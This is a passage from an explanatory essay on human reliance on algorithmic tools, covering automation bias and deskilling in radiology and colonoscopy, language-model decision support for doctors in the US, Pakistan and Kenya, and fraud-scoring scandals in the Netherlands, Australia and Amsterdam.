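Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. A hospital that judged its junior radiologists by their results with a reliable tool would see little of this gap. The suggestions were wrong in almost a third of the later cases, far more often than would be acceptable in a real product. Rarer errors may be even harder to notice, if the laboratory findings on consistently accurate automation apply to radiologists.

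In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI prediction, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI prediction did not. The radiologists gave the prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated the two as independent evidence although both were based on the same image.

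A hypothetical example shows why the second mistake matters. Before looking at an X-ray, a radiologist thinks the patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. She sees a shadow on the image that multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. The AI's result is based on the same shadow and would also multiply the odds by four. If she treats it as new evidence, she gets odds of 16 to 9, or a 64% chance. The correct figure is still 31%, because she has already counted the shadow.

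Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan, so no case was left to the AI alone.

Doctors' own reports are a poor guide to whether the software misleads them. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 crossover experiment in which AI made clinicians faster and more accurate overall, but nearly half of the errors they made with its help were associated with its misleading influence. The clinicians interviewed all denied that it had misled them.

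### Polish colonoscopies without the software

Long use of AI may also affect how doctors work without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video and marks suspicious spots as they appear. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, the software raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, by 8.1 percentage points.

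Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software at the end of 2021. As part of a larger trial, the clinics used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

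Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and become less attentive without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

However, the study was observational, and the clinics became much busier after AI was introduced. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the extra workload could explain the fall in detection. The workload grew mainly because Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the clinics take more people from the waiting list. Those people may have differed from earlier patients in ways the records don't show, since the reason for the examination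 was unknown in 37% of cases. Detection also fell most in the clinics that had started highest, which would happen if their earlier results had been partly luck.

In the examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was also below the original 28.4%, although the difference could be due to chance. If the software normally raises detection, a lower rate even with its help might mean that the patients or the workload had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI only partly made up for the doctors' lost vigilance.

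If they are right, trials of colonoscopy AI have probably overstated its benefits. Examinations with AI did 2.9 points better than those without it in the same months, but 3.1 points worse than those from before AI was introduced. Wang and Baiocchi warned of this distortion in trials where the same people work with and without a tool.

The harm to patients is also uncertain. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination barely changed, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a real decline.

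### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more:

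| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had AI. The experienced doctors may have had a modest loss after AI, but the margin of error rules out one as large as in Poland.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI from day to day, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, fading once the software is gone. That would make it more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, but doctors could still miss more polyps on days when the software was off. The Norwegian count also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not show any decline in finding those.

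A study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, is closer to the Polish situation because the doctors in it also continued to do some examinations without AI after its introduction. Their unaided detection did not decline, but the study lasted three years, so improvement from ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

This evidence does not settle what happens to doctors who learn with AI from the start. The Polish doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience. Even the inexperienced Norwegians had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, and several of them did only a few after the AI was removed. The most direct evidence is encouraging but very limited. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied just six doctors, and found that those trained with AI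 later did better on measures of quality than those trained conventionally.

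## Language-model advice to doctors

A language model answers a doctor in sentences, whereas a sepsis model gives her a number. If she types that a 60-year-old smoker has a swollen leg and is short of breath, the language model may suggest a clot in the lung, list the findings that fit and recommend a scan. If she adds that the scan was clear, it will suggest another diagnosis. She can also compare its reasons with what she knows about the patient. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes this as a key strength of these models.

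A language model can give reasons for a wrong answer that read as well as its reasons for a right one. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 patient records on which a model had commented in Kenyan clinics. The model had made up content in 3.4% of them, most often by spelling out an abbreviation wrongly or giving a mistaken drug name. Its reasoning from such a mistake can still be perfectly logical.

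Free text is also harder to test. The sepsis model computes its score from the same kinds of data for every patient, so researchers can measure its error rate from hospital records. A chatbot's error rate depends partly on what the doctor asks, so the most useful evidence comes from trials in which doctors question the chatbot themselves.

### A model that outscored the doctors using it

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from the end of 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. The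 graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8 points). The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the cases three times, and its median score was 92%.

If each point on the scoring sheet counts as an answer that is either right or wrong, GPT-4 alone had an error rate of 8%, and the doctors using it had one of 24%. By the error formula from the first section, those doctors must have lost about 17% of the model's right answers (0.16/0.92), even if they corrected none of its errors. They may have seen those answers and rejected them, or they may never have seen them because they asked narrower questions than the researchers, who had refined their prompt beforehand.

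Goh and colleagues favour the second explanation and suggest either training doctors to write better prompts or building ready-made prompts into hospital software. Doctors may also have stuck to their first impression and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Doctors got no points for a box they left empty, and a model can fill in every box in seconds. A busy doctor who recognises the disease may not bother to write down all the findings against two other diagnoses, and her patient may be no worse off. On the final diagnosis alone, the doctors with GPT-4 did somewhat better than those without, though this difference could also be due to chance.

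### Attempts to close the gap

In a later trial from Goh's group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided what to do for the patients in five cases. This time GPT-4 helped, though modestly, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026).

Other researchers tested the proposed remedies. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions for working through a diagnosis with a doctor, so that less depended on the doctor's prompts. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested access to a model among 60 doctors in Pakistan who had first been trained in how such models work. The *Real-Time* paper concludes from recent work of this kind that benefits may be larger when doctors have had training or when the model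 is part of a collaborative procedure.

The same paper describes a trial of its own, in which a voice-based system made suggestions during simulated consultations, while doctors were still asking questions. The doctors showed signs of over-reliance. Any remedy that gets doctors to accept more of the advice carries this risk, since they may accept more of the bad advice too.

### Deliberately wrong advice in Pakistan

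In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors in a language model's advice would mislead doctors trained to evaluate it critically. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included this training. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. For the top diagnosis, the most accurate answer earned full marks and a reasonable alternative earned half, according to the registry entry on MedPath.

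| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group received good advice on three of its six cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the whole loss came from the other three, where it would average about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis.

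Qazi and colleagues attribute the fall to automation bias, which probably explains much of it. But the trial had no group without advice, so it measured how much worse doctors did with bad advice than with good advice, not how much worse they did than with none. Some of the doctors given wrong advice may have ignored it and diagnosed the case as well as they would have alone, and they would still have scored below colleagues to whom the model gave the right answer.

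All the doctors had taken the course, so it did not fully protect them. No untrained doctors took part, so it is unknown whether the course helped at all. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists most, and the same may be true of doctors using language models. The Pakistani trial was also small. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, and the published results cover 44.

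### A model that checks the clinician's notes

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, clinicians make a decision first, and a language model then checks it for mistakes. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and often work without a senior colleague to ask.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o inside the clinic's record system. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to the model, which returns a colour, usually within three seconds. Green means no concerns. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, though she can still leave her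 decision unchanged. Penda adjusted the thresholds repeatedly to avoid the alert fatigue that sepsis alarms cause.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave it to about half of the clinicians in each clinic, chosen at random. For the rest, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

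At first, access to the tool made little difference, much as in Goh's trial. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both among clinicians who had the tool and among those who didn't. Penda's managers then began coaching clinicians to use the tool and showed each one how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with her colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

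To find out whether care had improved, 108 doctors read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the period after coaching began. The error rates are approximate and follow from the reductions that the paper reports:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
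| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The study found treatment errors in more than half of all visits. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that such high starting rates and an unusual way of measuring errors may have inflated the improvement. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained an error. They also judged care from the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the 32% improvement in history-taking may reflect more documentation rather than better care. Because the coaching was about using AI Consult, the study can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the software.

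Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits whose first check produced a red alert also fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed level among clinicians without it. This suggests that the skills of clinicians using the tool improved rather than declined, unless they had only learned to write notes that avoid red alerts.

OpenAI had an interest in the result. It supplied the model, paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda.

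### What happened to the patients

Korom and colleagues found no significant change in how patients fared. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but about 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide, since patients who received inappropriate medicines from a clinician were less likely to seek care elsewhere, presumably because they had been given the treatment they wanted.

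*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that measured harm more carefully. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with the same symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Doctors decided which cases counted as failures without knowing which group the patient was in.

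Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the result favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither result is distinguishable from no effect. The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that the tool would halve failures, from 2% to 1%. They estimate that the real effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Thirteen fewer would be well worth having for a tool whose model costs four cents per patient, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit.

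The notes did improve again. Experts were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. The trial gave clinicians no extra incentive to follow the alerts, which may be one reason the effect on patients was small or absent. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

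The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% fully or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases. Since most of the advice was good, clinicians must usually have erred by following it too little.

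### When a doctor's review still helps

Language models now outperform doctors on many written cases. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*, for example, reports a comparison with hundreds of physicians on diagnosis and care planning. By the error formula, a doctor who checks such a model's answers reduces errors only if she corrects more than she introduces.

The 1,469 Kenyan records give a rare estimate of d from real clinics. They date from July to September 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version of AI Consult. The physicians who reviewed them judged the model's advice actively harmful in 115 records, and in 67 of those the harmful advice appeared in the clinician's final notes. Clinicians had therefore kept out 48 of 115, so d was about 0.42. (Penda's own staff had earlier rated 99 of the tool's answers and found none unsafe. If the true rate was 7.8%, luck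 can hardly explain that, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards.)

With the model's error rate at 7.8% and d at 0.42, review corrects as many errors as it introduces when clinicians spoil 3.5% of the right answers. If a better model erred in only 2% of cases, that limit would fall to 0.9%. Clinicians in the 2025 trial ignored 23% of red alerts completely. Ignoring an alert doesn't always leave an error behind, and the 23% and the 3.5% limit come from different versions of the tool. But the gap between them is so wide that letting clinicians overrule the tool may well have introduced more errors than it corrected.

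The same records are more favorable to the arrangement Penda uses, in which the model reviews the clinician's work. In 118 visits, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was gone from the final version. Harmful advice got through in 67 visits, so the tool did more good than harm if the removed risks and the harmful advice were about equally serious.

But the formula assumes that the model could have reached its answers without the clinician, and in these clinics it could not, because it worked from notes that a person had written after talking to the patient. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor, because clinicians had chosen and summarised the facts in every case. In three of the 12 safety reports that Penda reviewed in the first study, AI Consult could not have helped, because someone had left out the necessary details or the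 patient had gone home early.

Some of those details require a physical examination. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch something she would have missed on any other day, but she could only put the whoosh in the notes because she had listened with a stethoscope.

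This is a strong argument for having a clinician in the room, but a weaker one for giving her the final decision, since a nurse could examine the child and type in the findings, and the model could choose the treatment. A better argument for a veto is that the clinician who saw the patient knows things that never reach the notes, or that the model mishandles even when they are recorded. One Penda clinician complained that the tool showed red when she prescribed injections, even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

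Rare but deadly errors are another reason for clinicians to review a model's advice, since stopping a few of them can outweigh making some minor decisions worse. Clinicians might not stop many, though, given the 67 harmful recommendations that got through and the doctors in Pakistan who followed planted errors. They can also report the errors they notice, and because a model may repeat the same mistake in every clinic that uses it, one report can protect many patients. Penda's clinicians could mark bad advice with a thumbs-down, and the share of such ratings fell from about 13% to between 4% and 7% after Penda revised the model's instructions.

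Patients also have to consent to how they are treated. In the 2025 trial, researchers told patients that software with AI would assist the clinician. Someone who agrees to that expects the clinician to decide, which doesn't happen if the clinician accepts every suggestion unread. Patients could also agree to let a model decide alone, if somebody asked them plainly and a person remained available to those who refused. Consent therefore doesn't require a doctor to review every case, as long as patients are told truthfully whether a doctor actually does.

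Responsibility for mistakes is also unclear. Kenya's regulator of medical devices decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, and in the trial the treating clinicians kept full responsibility for their patients. Early in the first study, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after a visit in which the model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At that time the alerts did not always appear on the screen, and the software did not yet record whether anyone had acknowledged them. Penda's reviewers could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

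## Fraud scores in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Clinicians at Penda could make bad advice harmless by ignoring it, but a score that selects files for checking can do harm even when the official decides independently, because the check itself can cost the person money. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used such a score on applications for childcare benefit. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, though the algorithm caused only part of the harm. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

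The benefit covers a third of day-care costs for high earners and up to 96% for the poorest families. The tax authority pays it in advance and works out the final amount after the year ends, so an honest family may have to pay some of it back. Paying before checking also makes fraud easier. In one notorious case, criminals brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, then claimed benefits in their names. Enforcement had been getting tougher since 2011, and this case made it tougher still.

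### From application to selected file

Suppose a Polish citizen who works as a cleaner in Rotterdam applies for help paying for her daughter's day care. Software calculates the amount and drafts an award. Once a month, the "risk classification model" estimates how likely each application is to be incorrect, and the system then turns all the drafts into formal decisions and prepares the payments.

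The fullest account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax authority trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the day-care centre. Each indicator was worth a number of points, and the total became a risk score between 0 and 1.

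One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. On the May 2018 scorecard, it was worth either 8 points or −1. The director of the benefits office told investigators that not being Dutch raised the risk, but that nobody could get a high score for that reason alone. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch.

Officials received the 100 applications with the highest scores each month. If the cleaner's application was among them, her payment could be delayed while an official checked her details, phoned her or asked for documents. The official knew that the system had selected the file but could not see which indicators had raised the score. If everything was in order, he paid her what she was due, including any arrears.

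The director said the model was meant to catch mistakes early and so spare families large repayments later. That was a reasonable aim, because a parent who has entered the wrong income is better off hearing about it in January than after a year of overpayments.

### How a check became a debt

In Allegheny County, screeners could correct some wrong scores because they could see in the records what the tool had missed. But the Dutch official could not tell that the cleaner's citizenship was one reason he had been sent her file, so he could not discount it. He knew only that the file was considered suspicious, which gave him a reason to keep looking until he found something.

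The model predicted which applications were incorrect, and an application can be incorrect without being fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that a missing signature on the day-care contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution, was enough for the tax authority to reclaim the entire benefit.

Suppose the cleaner's day care costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers 90%, or €10,800. She should pay the other €1,200 but manages only €900, so the day-care centre receives €11,700. A proportional rule would entitle her to 90% of that, €10,530, and she would have to repay €270. Under the rule the tax authority applied, she had to repay the full €10,800, 40 times as much.

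The tax authority then treated a large debt as evidence of bad faith, even when a rule had turned a small mistake into that debt. Officials could label a parent a fraudster however small the mistake. If a parent with that label had to repay more than €3,000, the tax authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let her pay in instalments. According to Amnesty International, it used this threshold solely to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster.

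Parents had to prove they were entitled to the money, but the tax authority consistently refused to tell them what was wrong or missing. The cleaner could have sent in every invoice she had and still lost because of a signature nobody had mentioned.

In one mother's case, the tax authority reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, some of it rightly, and seized part of her wages, which left her €1,359 a month. She said she lost her home twice. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that a court in The Hague later held the State liable to her three children as well, though it considered the family exceptional.

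To find this kind of harm, an auditor would have to look at what happened to families after the check. Error rates would not reveal it, because when the model flags an application with a missing signature and the official confirms that the signature is missing, both are accurate.

The choice of which files to check can also distort the next version of a model. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 families, and 20% of the applications in each group contain a mistake. If officials check 100 files from the first group and 10 from the second, they will find about 20 mistakes in the first and 2 in the second. If the developers then treat every unchecked file as correct, the first group will seem ten times as error-prone.

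### What the model added to a harsh policy

Amnesty International calls the model "a small but important" aspect of the scandal, and the figures support "small". The government has recognised more than 43,000 parents as victims, and some of the disputed repayments date from before the model existed. At 100 files a month, the model would have selected about 7,000 applications in its first six years, and the tax authority presumably treated some of those parents properly. The model's total may have been higher, since the benefits office also said that it checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8.

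Officials selected many families for scrutiny without using fraud scores. A team set up in 2013, known by its Dutch initials CAF, looked for organised fraud, mainly at day-care providers. Staff also searched their databases by nationality. After an alert about possible fraud by 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Some civil servants referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

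Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, has published figures that compare how unevenly the different methods affected people of foreign descent:

| Method or label | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| CAF investigations | 16.10 | not available |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Fraud blacklist (FSV) | 5.25 | 3.90 |

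An odds ratio of 8.39 means that if the model selected 1 in 101 people of Dutch descent, it would select about 1 in 13 people of foreign descent. The model was badly skewed, but the CAF investigations were about twice as skewed in 2014. The ratios do not show how much of the gap came from the citizenship indicator. People of foreign descent who were Dutch citizens got no extra points from it, so other indicators may have contributed. Removing it might not have closed the gap.

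The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much money as possible whether or not the accusations were true.

The model mostly affected which families were checked, while the law and the office's policies determined how much a check could cost them. If the rules had required proportional repayment, the score would still have been discriminatory, but the cleaner would have owed €270. If the tax authority had selected families at random under the same harsh rules, it would have ruined different families.

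### Inquiries and fines

Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could get people into serious financial trouble, and the National Ombudsman found in 2017 that the tax authority's approach was disproportionately harsh. Parliament did not appoint a committee of inquiry until July 2020. According to Amnesty International, the committee found in its December report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that for years parents had no chance of proving their innocence. The cabinet resigned a month later. It also admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to be investigated.

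The data protection authority found three violations. The tax authority had kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, which it did not need. It had also used nationality in the risk model, when a less intrusive method would have worked, and to look for organised fraud. The regulator judged both uses discriminatory. The model had an indicator for citizenship but none for residence status, although a foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence.

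In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that this answer was not entirely complete. By then the citizenship indicator had been removed, but only because it no longer helped to predict mistakes.

In December 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for these violations. A second fine, of €3.7 million, followed in April 2022, according to the law firm Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023). It concerned the FSV blacklist, on which the tax authority had recorded suspected and proven fraud, along with information requests from other agencies. The list covered at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesspeople, and staff also consulted it when they built risk models, according to the decision published by Officiële bekendmakingen.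 Both fines came out of public money, so they were more a public rebuke than a punishment for any individual.

Amnesty International concluded that the model amounted to racial profiling. The government replied that considering whether someone is a Dutch citizen does not make nationality a risk factor. That reply is unconvincing, because whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen changed their score.

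The problems extended beyond childcare benefit. A document from Officiële bekendmakingen (2025) found that the tax authority had processed data unlawfully in another system, RAM, and had distinguished between people on grounds including nationality, without any known justification. That August, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) urged the tax authority to plan how it would test its selection tools against rules including the right not to be subject to automated decisions.

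### Compensation in 2026

Every parent the government recognises as a victim gets at least €30,000. About 69,000 people applied. By February 2026 all of them had received a decision, but about 7,400 had objections pending, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026).

Parents who lost more, such as a house or a job, can claim extra compensation. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reported in March that about 19,000 had done so and 3,300 had received compensation. One commission had 9,000 parents waiting and would have needed 15 years to help them, so the government asked those parents to choose a faster route. Most claimants prefer a foundation that listens to their story before it assesses the damage. It settles about 300 cases a month but would need to settle at least 675 to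 meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that the cabinet sent parliament a bill in October 2026 to clarify the steps and deadlines.

The government also seems to have made large mistakes in compensating victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people closely involved in the assessments said that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases had delayed help for actual victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

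Those sources are anonymous, but one court case illustrates what may have gone wrong. A family received about €690,000 because the government assumed that the tax authority had stopped their benefit without warning. A court has since accepted records showing that the authority repeatedly wrote to the mother asking for evidence, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*. Auditors confirmed only in 2025 that those records were reliable. The family's lawyer disputes the ruling and expects to appeal.

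If NRC's figure is right, up to about 23,000 of the recognised parents are genuine victims. That is still roughly three times the number of applications the model would have selected at 100 a month.

### Robodebt in Australia

Dutch officials opened each selected file, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, largely removed human checks and raised debts by calculation. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared those reports with the tax office's annual figures and spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, a method called income averaging.

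Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaging treats her as earning A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and the department demands money she never owed. To prove she doesn't owe it, she may need old payslips, because the scheme went back to 2010. Averaging is accurate for people whose pay never varies, but many people who need benefits for part of a year have irregular work.

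The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based on income averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) recounts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that averaging was inaccurate and broke the law on calculating income. Mothers told the commission about children who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

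Several people could have stopped Robodebt. In early 2015 another department warned that income averaging might require a change in the law. LSJ reports that the proposal that went to cabinet did not disclose how the department would use averaging, and that the commission found it misleading. Tribunals later rejected averaging in numerous individual cases, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

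### Who answered for it

The Dutch cabinet took collective political responsibility within a month of the parliamentary report. Consequences for individuals are harder to find. According to a note in Amnesty International's report, the newspaper Trouw reported in January 2021 that prosecutors would not open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

Australia tried harder to identify the individuals responsible. The Royal Commission referred six officials to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, and five of them also to the body that disciplines public servants. In June 2024 the anti-corruption commission declined to investigate because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose sanctions itself, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*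 reported that by then the disciplinary body had found that four current and three former public servants had breached their duties, and that seven more cases were open. The available sanctions ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion, which has little effect on people who have already left.

The anti-corruption commission reinvestigated after all, and heard 39 witnesses in private. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an Independent Australia opinion piece that criticises the secrecy, says the commission's report all but exonerated the senior public servant Kathryn Campbell and Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015.

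Neither scandal fits Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone well, since junior staff did not take most of the blame. Claimants were blamed at first, although they had even less control over the system than the operators she describes. After the Australian debts were overturned, investigators could trace the averaging method back to a written proposal. In the Netherlands, the score, the officials, the rules and the collection policy together caused the harm, which made it easier for everyone involved to see the decisive mistake as someone else's.

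### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fraud score, Smart Check, that would avoid these failures. The city's welfare staff screen applications for mistakes and pass worrying applications to an investigator. Smart Check copied that first screening, according to Lighthouse Reports. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* says it used records such as addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims.

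According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city carried out data protection and human rights assessments and used an ethics guide. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so people can see what raised a score. It used 15 factors, none of them officially sensitive. Excluding sensitive factors is a sensible but limited precaution, because an address can reveal a good deal about where a family comes from.

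Braun, Geiger and Guo report in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* that Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had informally advised Amsterdam for almost two years, was shocked to hear that the city planned to score every welfare application.

Tests showed that the first version unfairly targeted migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a consultant's blog. The developers then reweighted the training data. To illustrate one common method with invented numbers, suppose that staff had flagged 30 of 100 applications from migrants and 20 of 100 from Dutch nationals. The developers would count each flagged application from a migrant as 0.83 of a case and each one from a Dutch national as 1.25, and adjust the unflagged applications to match. Both groups would then have 25 flags per 100 in the weighted data,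 and the model would be less likely to associate migrants with suspicion.

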